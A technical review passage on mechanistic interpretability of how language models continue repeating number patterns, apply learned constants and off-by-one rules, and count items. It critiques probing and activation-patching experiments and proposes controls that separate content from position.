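Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, tested this idea. Each prompt consisted of 29 different numbers between 0 and 999, with a comma after each, and Llama 3.1 8B had to predict the 30th. The first 16 numbers moved up and down in steps of at most 9, without using the same step twice. The remaining numbers repeated those steps in the same order from a new starting point. The start marker is token 0 and every comma is a token, so the numbers are at the odd positions. Part of one example looks like this:

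| Token | 1 | 3 | 5 | … | 25 | 27 | … | 33 | 35 | 37 | … | 55 | 57 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 403 | 405 | 400 | … | 417 | 409 | … | 436 | 438 | 433 | … | 444 | 450 | **442** |
| Step | – | +2 | −5 | … | +6 | −8 | … | +20 | +2 | −5 | … | +7 | +6 | **−8** |

The last step in the prompt is +6, from 444 to 450. The same step occurred earlier at token 25, followed by −8 at token 27, so the answer is 450 − 8 = 442. Chowdhury and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer with an induction mechanism that matches differences instead of tokens.

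Other rules lead to the same answer. The second part of the sequence equals the first part plus 33, so the model could also add 33 to the 409 at token 27. The two calculations differ only in their order:

450 + (409 − 417) = 409 + (450 − 417) = 442

The step to be applied is also at token 27 in every prompt, 31 tokens before the final comma. A model that had detected the length of the cycle could attend back that far without comparing any differences, so correct answers can't show which rule the model uses.

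### How well the model continues the sequence

On 10,000 sequences, Llama's answers were wrong by 4.27 on average, with an R² of 0.9958. Chowdhury and colleagues consider this strong performance, but they don't compare it with a simpler rule. Their description of the data allows a rough comparison. If all steps from −9 to 9 except 0 are equally likely, a model that just repeats the last number is wrong by (1 + 2 + … + 9)/9 = 5 on average, which is only slightly worse than Llama.

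R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers. Because the answers range over hundreds while the steps are at most 9, anything close to the last number gets a high score. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, their variance is about 83,000, which gives:

| | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last number (calculated) | 5 | 32 | 0.9996 |
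| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.27 | about 350 (calculated from R²) | 0.9958 |

Repeating the last number does better than the model by this measure. Llama's squared error is also large for an average error of 4.27, so a few of its answers must be far off. It might solve most sequences exactly and fail badly on some, or solve only a few. The share of exactly correct answers would distinguish these cases, but neither error measure does.

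All patching experiments used 100 sequences that the model had solved exactly. Choosing one of the 18 possible steps at random would solve about 556 of the 10,000 sequences, so finding 100 solved sequences proves little about the model's ability. But lucky guesses should weaken a patching effect rather than create one, so the experiments can still show how the model works when it does use the pattern.

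### Reading the step from hidden states

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained linear probes on 4,500 sequences and tested them on 500 others. From about layer 7, a probe could predict the step at token 27 from that token's hidden state with an R² above 0.8. Another probe predicted the last number from the hidden state at token 57, but less accurately in deeper layers. As a control, they tried to predict the step from the hidden state at token 57. The R² was negative, so they concluded that the model stores the step locally.

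That control is weak, because each hidden state has 4,096 entries and the probe therefore had almost as many weights as training examples. An ordinary linear regression then fits a lot of noise. If the hidden states are roughly normally distributed, its expected squared error on new examples is larger than that of the best linear probe by a factor of

1 + 4,096/(4,500 − 4,096 − 1) ≈ 11

The R² on new examples would be negative unless the best linear probe explained more than 91% of the variance, so token 57 could still hold a good deal of information about the step even though the probe failed there. The success at token 27 is stronger than it looks, because by the same calculation an R² of 0.8 implies that the best linear probe would explain about 98% of the variance.

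Even so, the probe doesn't show that the model has calculated a difference. If the hidden state at token 27 contains both 409 and 417, a linear probe can do the subtraction itself.

### Moving a step into a flat sequence

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the model uses the stored step by copying hidden states into a target run in which every number was 100. If the state at token 27 supplies −8 and the model adds it to the last number, the answer should be 92. This is a good test because neither prompt leads to 92 on its own.

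They replaced the hidden state at one position at a time, from layer l to the end of the network. They also replaced the queries at the final comma, from layer l+1 onwards, with those from the source run. They did not replace the hidden states at the last number or the final comma, so the model still had to take the 100 from the target run.

The probability of the predicted answer rose sharply for token 27 when the substitution began at about layer 14, which made layer 15 the first with borrowed queries. Mamidanna and colleagues similarly found that layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B move the operands of a sum to the last position.

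This result favours a rule based on differences over the rule of adding 33. A model that took the 409 from token 27 and added a constant would not be expected to answer 92. Token 27 could still hold both numbers, with later layers subtracting them.

The experiment shows that the model can use a stored step once its attention is directed there, but not that it finds the step by matching the two +6 steps. A flat sequence doesn't direct the model's attention to token 27, so Chowdhury and colleagues supplied queries from a run in which the model had already located the relevant position. Those queries might instead encode how far back to attend. Copying the state at token 25 and measuring the probability of 106 would at least show whether the borrowed queries select −8 or retrieve whatever step is available.

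### Which tokens the heads attend to

Chowdhury and colleagues next copied the output of one head at a time at the final comma, without borrowing a query. They scored each earlier token by multiplying the head's effect on the predicted answer, the head's attention to that token, and the length of the token's value vector. The five highest scores were at tokens 57, 33, 27, 55 and 25.

In their interpretation, tokens 55 and 57 provide the last step, token 25 is where that step occurred before, and token 27 provides the next step. Token 33 marks the start of the repetition. In the published example, the sequence also jumps by 20 there, more than twice the largest ordinary step, so token 33 may stand out for that reason alone.

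The scores are only loosely causal. Suppose copying a head's output raises the predicted answer's probability by 0.2, and the head gives token 57 a weight of 0.7 and token 27 a weight of 0.3. If their value vectors are equally long, token 57 gets more than twice the score of token 27, even if token 27 caused the whole effect. Tokens 25, 27 and 57 would also matter if the rule were to add a constant, since 450 − 417 gives the 33 to add to 409.

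### Swapping two keys

The last experiment tested whether the model finds the step by its content or its position. Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of tokens 25 and 27 in the original sequence from a chosen layer onwards, while holding both tokens' values at their original settings. They reasoned that keys carry positional cues and values carry the steps, so a model that relied on position should retrieve +6 instead of −8 and answer 456 instead of 442.

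The probability of 456 rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more likely. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that position contributes, but that the steps themselves have more influence on the model's output.

But keys also carry content. An induction head works because the key at C contains information about the preceding B. If the model matches differences, the key at token 27 should encode that the previous step was +6. Moving this key to token 25 would direct attention to the wrong value, so a purely content-based account also predicts a higher probability for 456.

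Other experiments confirm that the content of keys can direct attention. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B examples of a task, some of which were ambiguous because they fit more than one rule. Some heads attended more to the unambiguous examples. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous ones, keeping the final query fixed, this difference disappeared.

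In Chowdhury and colleagues' notation, the swapped keys are already rotated. If the query is the same, swapping them gives token 25 exactly the attention that token 27 would have received, and vice versa. This is true whether the original attention was due to content or position, so the experiment can't show which one caused it.

The correct answer's lead is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose sequences that the model had solved, so the correct answer, 442, started ahead. A copy of the −8 may also have reached the last position before the swap began or through another token, such as the comma after 409. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest instead that the value at token 27 contains the information that this step follows the last observed one. That is possible, but the swap doesn't test it.

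### How far a two-token move turns a key

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists a rotary base of 500,000 and 128 entries per head for Llama 3.1 8B. When a key moves by two tokens, the fastest of the 64 pairs therefore turns by 2 radians, about a third of a circle, and the slowest by at most 0.000005 radians. Forty-nine of the pairs turn by less than 0.1 radians.

Heads that retrieve content seem to rely mainly on the slow pairs. Bayram studied heads that retrieve a random passphrase from a long text. Zeroing the 32 slowest of their 128 dimensions reduced recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. By contrast, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines heads that always attend a fixed number of tokens back, even in random text. Before rotation, these heads' queries are nearly the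 same for every token, as are their keys, and the fast and medium pairs determine where the heads attend.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the rotary score into two terms to measure this difference. For a single rotary pair and a distance of Δ tokens, the split is

kᵀR(Δθ)q = kᵀq + kᵀ(R(Δθ) − I)q

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The first term depends only on content, and the second contains all the influence of distance. Bento calculated from the weights how large the second term can be relative to the first, averaged over many distances. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7–30% on this measure.

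Llama 3.1 was not one of the four models, but if the heads it uses to retrieve steps resemble ordinary induction heads, swapping the keys of tokens 25 and 27 mostly moves content and hardly changes position.

### A control that separates content from position

To separate the two influences, a researcher can swap the keys' contents and their rotations independently. Let c(25) and c(27) be the keys at tokens 25 and 27 before rotation. The key paired with the value at token 27 can then have either content and the rotation for either position, and the key at token 25 gets the remaining content and rotation.

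The table shows the attention weight on the value at token 27 for three hypothetical heads, assuming each attends only to tokens 25 and 27. The first head gives token 27 a lead of 4 because of its content, and the second gives it the same lead because of its position. In the third, content and position each contribute 2.

| Keys | Content head | Positional head | Mixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
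| Contents swapped, rotations kept | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Rotations swapped, contents kept | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Both swapped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Swapping both has the same effect on all three heads. This is the swap of rotated keys that Chowdhury and colleagues describe. Only the two middle rows distinguish the heads, but running all four conditions also shows whether the two influences add up. They may not in a real rotary head, because rotation acts on the content.

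Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Urrutia and colleagues swapped keys before rotation, as in the second row, to classify heads. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* held queries and keys fixed before rotation and changed only the rotations, either by removing them or by assigning tokens different positions. Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations of two versions of the queries and keys with two versions of the values. Nobody appears to have combined these interventions for number sequences.

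A different prompt could separate the rules without any intervention. If the example ended in "444, 446," instead of "444, 450,", the last step would be +2, which was followed by −5 both times before. Matching differences would then give 446 − 5 = 441, looking back to the usual position would give 446 − 8 = 438, and adding 33 to the 409 would give 442. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise uses separate causal models for retrieval by position and by content, in tasks where a model must recall which items belong together.

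### Adding a constant learned from examples

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied a simpler rule, adding a constant k to a number. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five examples, such as "5→8" and "20→23", followed by a new number. The constant was between 1 and 30 and stayed the same within a prompt. The model got 87% of the answers right.

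To find the heads that carry k, the researchers averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts with the same k. They then added a weighted sum of these averages to the hidden state in a prompt without examples. They trained the weights to produce the right answer with as few heads as possible, which left 33 of the model's 1,024 heads. Adding up these heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy without examples. The 33 heads with the largest individual patching effects gave only 31%, so testing heads one at a time was a poor way to find a group that works together.

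Many of the 33 heads might only make the model produce a number. To remove only the information about k, Hu and colleagues mean-ablated heads, averaging their outputs over all constants. Accuracy was still 79% when only three heads kept their information about k: heads 1 and 2 in layer 15 and head 6 in layer 13.

In ordinary prompts with five examples, mean-ablating these three heads reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. Ablating three other heads from the list usually made almost no difference. The three heads are important, but the model must have another source of information about k, since it still solves almost half of the problems.

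Each head's output has 128 entries, but six directions captured 97% of its variation across the 30 constants. Keeping only those directions in all three heads lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. Within these directions, the researchers found six waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four shorter waves encode the units digit of k, and the two longer ones encode its rough size. When the researchers kept only the shorter waves in the strongest head, the model usually got the units digit right but often missed the full answer. Removing those waves caused errors in the units digit, which accounted for nearly all the wrong answers.

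These periods resemble those other researchers found in ordinary addition, so a constant inferred from examples may reach the last position in a form the model's usual adder can process. But Hu and colleagues didn't trace the addition itself.

The strongest head takes its information mainly from the second number of each example. In a prompt whose examples used different constants, the signal from each second number matched the difference within its own example. This resembles the step at token 27 in Chowdhury and colleagues' sequences. The evidence reflects the model's computation somewhat more directly than a probe's results would, because the method reads the hidden state with the head's own weights.

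The signals from the five examples also tend to offset one another's errors. Across prompts with the same k, when one example's signal was unusually strong, the others were often weaker. The negative correlations between pairs of examples added up to −2.01 on average, and the positive ones to 0.27. If the five signals are scaled to a variance of 1 each, the variance of their sum is

5 + 2 · (0.27 − 2.01) = 1.52

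compared with 5 if they were independent. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, but do not know how it works. Changing one example's signal and measuring whether later ones respond would test whether the model really corrects errors.

### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, a model sees examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and should answer 7 to "3+3=". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* tested six models on this task. All of them picked up the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi 4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

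Using path patching between prompts with ordinary and off-by-one examples, the researchers traced the extra step in Gemma 2 9B. They propose the following mechanism:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model prepares to answer 2.
2. At the 3 that follows, heads that attend to the previous token register the gap between the expected and the actual answer.
3. At the final "=", six function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples and add the "plus one" to the hidden state.
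4. Heads in the last two layers help settle the output, though their exact role is unclear.

Ablating these six heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whereas ablating six random heads had little effect. The intact model was 86% accurate with 16 examples, but the researchers searched for the circuit with only four, where accuracy was 33%. The paths they found therefore come partly from prompts on which the model failed.

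The circuit is also incomplete. With only its heads active, it recovered 78.4% of the change in logit difference between ordinary and off-by-one addition, but the ordinary sum still led by 0.56 logits on average. In the full model, the off-by-one answer led by 1.26. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, enough to put the off-by-one answer slightly ahead. One of the function induction heads is in layer 25, an earlier layer than that of any previous-token head on the researchers' list, so it must get its information by another route.

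The heads contribute different parts of the rule. The researchers added each head's output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number. One head favoured the next number, another favoured all larger digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it. Adding the outputs of nine heads together changed the model's answer from 3 to 4.

Some of these heads changed their effect when the examples were off by −2, −1 or 2. A fixed successor head could in principle explain a rule of "plus one", but not this change. Ablating the original six heads also reduced performance on a simple letter cipher and on multiple-choice questions whose answers had been shifted by one letter. The heads therefore seem to carry a more general kind of shift.

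Tests with addition in base 8 show that this mechanism has limits. In base 8, 13+35 is 50 rather than 48, and 25+16 is 43 rather than 41, while 60+16 is 76, as in base 10. Gemma made the right adjustment in 16% of cases like the first and 14% of cases like the second. In cases like the third, it correctly made no adjustment 93% of the time. It could sometimes infer that an answer needed a shift, but it could not reliably infer when the shift applied.

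### A number, a difference or a function

In all three tasks, the model must find a gap between two quantities. The tasks differ in where the quantities come from and how the model must choose among the gaps.

| | Adding a constant | Repeating differences | Off-by-one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between | The two numbers in an example | Neighbouring numbers | The model's expected sum and the answer given |
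| What reaches the last position | A number, k | A difference, such as −8 | A function, "plus one" |
| Which gaps fit the rule | All of them | One of 15 different steps | All of them |
| Layers where heads pass it on | 13 and 15 (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | About 15 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 23 to 26 (Llama 3 8B), 25 to 39 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The layers at which these values arrive fit the order of the calculations. A constant or a difference has to arrive before the model adds it to the last number, and the layer 18 MLP is central to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The "plus one" applies to the result of a sum, so it can arrive later.

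Calling "plus one" a function is partly a matter of interpretation, since it could also be the number 1, to be used in a second addition. Its attention heads directly make some answers more likely and others less likely, and the model also uses them to shift letters, which both suggest it is a function.

The more important difference is in which examples a head attends to. For a constant or an off-by-one rule, every example contains the same gap, so a head can attend to all of them and combine the information. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, in other tasks, the combined output of the heads that carry the rule was close to a weighted sum of the outputs for individual examples.

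For repeating differences, combining all the steps would give the wrong answer, so the model has to select one. Chowdhury and colleagues supplied the query for this selection. The other two studies therefore support the idea that models can store and pass on differences, but not the claim that Llama finds the right difference by matching the step before it.

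## Counting

When a model counts, every item must contribute equally to the total, whereas the model uses only one difference to continue a repeating pattern. Counting is also the hardest case for substitution experiments. The count usually rises with position, so a hidden state that encodes position can be mistaken for one that encodes the count.

Suppose a model has to count the cats in a list. The target prompt contains "cat, cat, cat" and the source prompt contains "cat, cat, cat, cat, cat". A researcher copies the hidden state at the last cat in the source list to the last cat in the target list, and the answer changes from 3 to 5. The copied state may hold a running count of 5, or it may hold only a position, from which later layers work out the count. Both explanations predict the same answer. A probe can't distinguish them either, because a probe that reads the position would also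 get the count right.

The researcher therefore needs lists in which position stays the same while the count changes. Both of these prompts start with the question "How many cats?":

- source: "cat, dog, cat, dog, cat" (3 cats)
- target: "cat, dog, dog, dog, cat" (2 cats)

The last cat is the fifth item in both lists, but one list has two cats and the other has three. If the last cat's hidden state holds a running count that the model uses, copying the state from the three-cat list into the two-cat list should change the answer from 2 to 3. If the state holds only a position, the answer should stay at 2. It could also stay at 2 because the model counts the earlier items again and ignores the copied count, so a changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one. As a check, the state can be copied between "cat, dog, cat" and "cat, dog, dog, dog, cat", which both contain two cats but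 have the last cat at different positions. If the state holds only a count, the answer should not change.

Good performance on plain lists is weak evidence of which quantity a model uses. The length of a plain list equals the position of its last item, so a model could report the length without keeping a separate count. In *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5 9B always gave the correct length of lists with up to 20 items. When asked for the item at a given position in a 20-item list, it was right 83.9% of the time if the position was given from the start, but only 16.1% if it was given from the end. The model evidently can't combine the length it reports with a position to work backwards.

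### Why an average loses the total

Attention makes counting harder because its weights always sum to one, so a head outputs an average that preserves proportions but not totals. Suppose every cat has a value of 1 and every dog a value of 0. A head that attends equally to all items outputs the share of cats, which is 1/2 for both "cat, dog" and "cat, dog, cat, dog". A head that attends only to cats outputs 1 however many there are, because each additional cat reduces the weight on the others.

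A token that appears exactly once solves the problem. If the head attends equally to the cats and to a start marker with a value of 0, its output for k cats is k/(k+1):

| List | Cats | Attention to all items | Attention to cats only | Attention to cats and start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| cat, dog, cat, dog | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| cat, dog, cat, dog, cat, dog | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

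Each additional cat changes the output by less. Going from one cat to two changes it by 1/6, while going from 50 to 51 changes it by 1/2,652. A model with limited precision will therefore confuse neighbouring counts once they are large enough.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) describes a related solution that uses the length of the text. If k of the first n tokens are cats, one head can supply k/n and another 1/n, and a later MLP can recover k from the two. At the last cat in "cat, dog, cat, dog, cat" (ignoring the commas), these values are 0.6 and 0.2, so k is 3. To produce 1/n, the model must recognise the first token, for example because it is a start marker.

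In "a a a a" without a start marker or a position encoding, every value vector is the same, so attention produces the same average at every position and all four hidden states end up identical. RoPE and ALiBi don't help, because they change only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Learned absolute position embeddings avoid this by making the hidden states different.

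### Counting under different encodings

In 2024, two groups trained small transformers from scratch to find out how position encodings affect counting. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, used sequences of 512 zeros, ones and square brackets. The brackets marked off four regions, and the model had to report the number of ones in each. The models had one encoder block and one decoder block, each with a single attention head. Those with a causal mask in the encoder far outperformed those without one. Among the causal models, the encodings compared as follows:

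| Encoding | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Best accuracy, close to 100%, but training often failed to find a good solution |
| RoPE | Nearly as accurate, and the most likely to find a good solution |
| Learned absolute | Considerably worse |
| ALiBi | Better with a weaker distance penalty, at chance level with a strong one |

The best model had no position encoding but had a start marker. Golkar and colleagues worked out its method from its attention patterns and value vectors. In the encoder, each 1 token attends only to the brackets before it. If it attends to them equally, the share of opening brackets is 1 in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third, 4/7 in the fourth, and 1/2 anywhere between regions. This share is therefore enough to identify the token's region. The decoder then attends to the 1 tokens in the requested region and to the start marker, as in the last column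 of the table of cats.

Models without a start marker used other tokens in its place. One used the closing brackets, which always numbered four in the training data. It still worked on sequences of 300 tokens but failed when there were only three regions. Another used the zeros, whose number depends on the length of the sequence. It failed on shorter sequences but worked with three regions. All of these models did equally well on ordinary test data. In the model that relied on zeros, blocking attention to them would presumably ruin the count, even though the task doesn't require counting zeros.

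The best rotary model relied on the pairs of dimensions that rotate most slowly, so position had little effect and the model learned the same method as the best model without a positional encoding. The models with absolute positional encodings attended more to certain positions, although no position mattered more than another in this task.

Chang and Bisk tested whether models can count further than they did in training. They trained transformers with up to four layers to output a running count after every item. Lists had at most 50 items in training (64 in one variant) and up to twice as many in the tests. In one task, the prompt began with a number from which the model had to count on, so that it saw all the number words up to 100 without ever counting more than 50 items. In another, the count restarted after every ten items. In a third, the model kept separate counts for ten letters, none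 of which appeared more than ten times, so only the length of the list was new. Four-layer models achieved the following accuracy on the longer lists:

| Task | No encoding | Fixed sine waves | Learned absolute | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count on from a given number | 46.1% | 48.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Restart after ten | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Separate counts for ten letters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |

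These are the best results from five training runs, each at its best point, so they show what is possible but may overstate how well a typical run does. RoPE's success at counting on disappeared when the test lists were four times as long as the training lists.

Models with RoPE and models with no positional encoding failed to restart the count after ten, even on lists of familiar length. The items were all identical and the lists had no start marker, so every position had the same hidden state. When counting on from a given number, the model can use that number as a marker. Chang and Bisk also tried a simpler way to teach larger counts, adding the sequence "1, 2, 3, …, 100" to the training data. With every encoding, the models learned to recite the sequence but got 0% of the counts above 50 right.

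Golkar and colleagues found some rotary models that learned to ignore position, whereas Chang and Bisk found that rotary attention scores for the same pair of letters varied a great deal with position, and that adding a start marker didn't help. The two studies used different tasks, architectures and test lengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A model with RoPE can count by content alone, but it doesn't always learn to do so in training. A researcher who intervenes on a rotary model therefore can't assume that it does or doesn't use position to count.

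### Prompt pairs that hide the use of position

A third study from 2024 shows how much the answer to that question depends on the prompts. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on prompts such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", where the right answer is 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. Every prompt contained three different letters, each between one and nine times. The model answered 99.53% of the test prompts correctly.

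To find out what an activation contains, they trained a second network to generate prompts that would produce nearly the same activation. Whatever these prompts have in common is what the activation records. They tested this on the "g" after the bar in a prompt with three earlier g's. Prompts generated from its activation before the first MLP had three or four g's, while those generated from its activation after the MLP always had three, so the MLP had made the count more precise. In the second layer, the colon attended to the letter after the bar. Prompts generated from the head's output at the colon still had the right count but used various letters, so the model had passed on the count and mostly dropped the identity of the letter.

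Huang and colleagues then checked this route by activation patching, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single character before the bar. They patched one activation after another and recorded how much each added to the effect. Patching the first-layer head's output at the letter after the bar was enough to switch the model's preference to the other count, and then patching the second-layer head at the colon added almost nothing. In the reverse order, the second-layer head accounted for the whole effect and the first-layer head added nothing. This is expected if the count travels along a single path through both heads.

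In a repeat of the experiment with random pairs, which could differ in every letter and in length, the position vectors now also had a notable effect. So did the first-layer attention output at the colon, which held a rough estimate of the length. The model combined its precise count with an estimate based on the length of the prompt.

The guess is useful because each letter's count correlates with the total length in the generated data. A prompt with 27 letters before the bar must contain each of its three letters nine times, and a prompt with three letters must contain each of them once. If the three counts are independent, the correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The one-character pairs couldn't reveal the guess because both prompts had the same length, so their position vectors were identical and patching them changed nothing. In the random pairs, count and length usually changed together,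 so separating their contributions requires comparing the two experiments.

### Letters in a word

The studies from 2026 examine counting in pretrained language models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts with answers evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

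Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they identified a letter's count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The hidden states contained this information whether or not the model answered correctly.

Word length could explain some of the probes' success. Longer words tend to contain more occurrences of any given letter, and Datta and colleagues grouped words by the number of occurrences but did not report matching them for length. This is another form of the confound between count and position, though length alone is unlikely to give accuracy above 80%.

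Datta and colleagues converted intermediate hidden states into token predictions to see where the models went wrong, and measured how far the probability of the model's final answer exceeded that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention layer and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the change (about 7.5 points) came from the last MLP. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

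The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The analysis covers only prompts that the model answered wrongly, and on those the wrong answer must either overtake the right one or start ahead of it. The gap would also widen if the late layers pushed the model towards a default answer such as "1" and the right answer had never led. Activation patching also offers some support, since copying the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B from a run with the right count weakened the model's preference for that count by 10–15%. The same experiments found no head that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. A more direct test would be to ablate the late components and check whether accuracy rises above a third.

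### Moving a running count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used longer lists of identical items to measure how far 205 models could count before being wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually stayed close to 100% up to the limit and then collapsed. Changing the item or the separator could move a model's limit severalfold, which would be surprising if the model counted abstract items.

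They then tested whether a running count can be moved between lists. With lists of 20 and 12 items, for instance, the experiment would work like this:

1. Run the model on the 20-item source list and on the 12-item target list.
2. Copy the hidden states of the last eight source items over those of the last eight target items, from layer 8 to the end of the network.
3. Add five more items to the target list and ask for the total.

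A model that continues from the copied states should answer 25, and one that counts the items in the text should answer 17. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the answer matched the prediction exactly in 10 of 13 held-out cases and was within one item of it in 12. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 50% to 100%. Writing the target's own states back changed none of the answers.

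Copying only the last one, two or four states had no effect. If the model kept its count in a single place, such as the state of the latest item, copying one state should have been enough. Dai and Fan conclude that the model works out the running count from several recent items. Alternatively, each item's state might hold the full count, in which case the unchanged states would still supply the old count and outweigh a few altered ones.

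On the pairs used to develop the method, the transfer worked when copying began at any layer from 2 to 8, but never at layer 9 or later. The count therefore seems to reach the new items at about that depth. Other models gave weaker results. Gemma 4 26B needed twelve states and followed the prediction in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b followed it in 7 of 18.

One control tested whether the copied states carried a count or a position. It used source and target lists with the same number of items but different amounts of padding, so that the items were at different positions. The answer stayed the same in all eight cases for gpt-oss-20b, which is evidence against absolute position. But padding in front of a list moves all its items equally, so each item's distance from the first stays the same. In a list of identical items, that distance determines the count, so the control can't distinguish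 a count from a relative position.

Position also affected whether the transfer worked. Copying keys and values that still carried the source's positions had no effect, but copying hidden states had an effect, and the model computes new keys from those at the target's positions. When Dai and Fan used padding to bring the target's positions closer to the source's, exact transfers became possible again in 7 of 11 cases where the positions had differed.

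In another experiment, they shifted the part of every item's hidden state that changes along the list, by the equivalent of up to eight items. At the most responsive layer, the answer changed by 0.43 for each item of shift in gpt-oss-20b, 0.52 in Gemma 4 26B and 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. It hardly changed in three other models. The shifted part accounted for 64% to 99.9% of the variation between items, so it probably included any information about position in the hidden state.

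Count and length are easier to separate in mixed lists, where the target item appears among distractors. In these lists, probes could read the two along nearly perpendicular directions. But a probe trained on lists of identical items didn't work on mixed lists, which suggests that it had not learned to read count alone. The models counted only 10% to 48% of the mixed lists correctly, even though the counts were well within their limits for identical items. Repeating the eight-state substitution on mixed lists of equal length would show more directly what the states encode.

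### Counting with a written trace

A model that writes down the items as it finds them can rely on its own text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* tested this by having Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count records about cities scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. Ordinary text fills the gaps between records, so a record's position is less informative about the count than it is in a plain list.

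When the models answered immediately, certain heads at the end of the prompt attended to many records together, but when the models reasoned first, heads attended to one record at a time, just before the model wrote it down. Ablating these heads increased how often the model missed the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and about 7 for random heads in the same layers.

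To find out where the final count comes from, the researchers kept the written trace fixed and set the hidden states of either the records or the trace to zero:

| What they blanked | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 70% |
| Records in the prompt | 97% | 70% |
| Written trace | 1% | 15% |

Once the trace is complete, the models therefore take the count from it and no longer need the original records. This is unsurprising for traces that number their items, because the last number is the answer. Part of the drop may also come from the disturbance caused by zeroing, which is a crude intervention, because the trace is much closer to the answer than the records are.

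In another experiment, using traces without numbers, the researchers replaced the hidden states of one written item with those of the next item from a different trace, for example the fifth item's states with the sixth's. If these states track the model's progress, the model should then skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when each item kept its own states. After nearly every success, the model also continued correctly to the record after that.

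This shows that the copied states determine what the model looks for next, but the model may not need a count for that. The states of the sixth item also contain the name of its city, so a model that finds that city in the passage and moves on to the next record would behave the same way. The paper acknowledges that the states carry both the count and the content of the record. Copying states between passages that list different cities at the same positions would help separate the two.

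Written reasoning can also undo the effect of a substitution. Dai and Fan applied their method to a task in which objects change places, and in some cases Gemma 4 26B's immediate answer reflected the copied state. When the model could reason before answering, it went through the swaps in the prompt again and gave the original answer in 38 of 39 such cases. Retracing the prompt is harder when the items are identical, because a note such as "12 so far" doesn't show which item it refers to.

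### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

In several of these models, a probe can read counts that don't seem to affect the answer. In all six models that Dai and Fan examined, a linear probe could read the count from the prompt's last token in every tested layer, with an R² of at least 0.94. Yet shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole final-layer state with the one from another prompt did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer, as it must. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, probes could read the running count at the records in the prompt, but shifting the last record's state along the probe's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the immediate answer.

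Bracket sequences make it easier to separate count from position, because the number of brackets still open, called the depth, rises and falls while the position only rises. In "([{}])", the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on such sequences, with 20 to 40 types of bracket. They measured how well the models chose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

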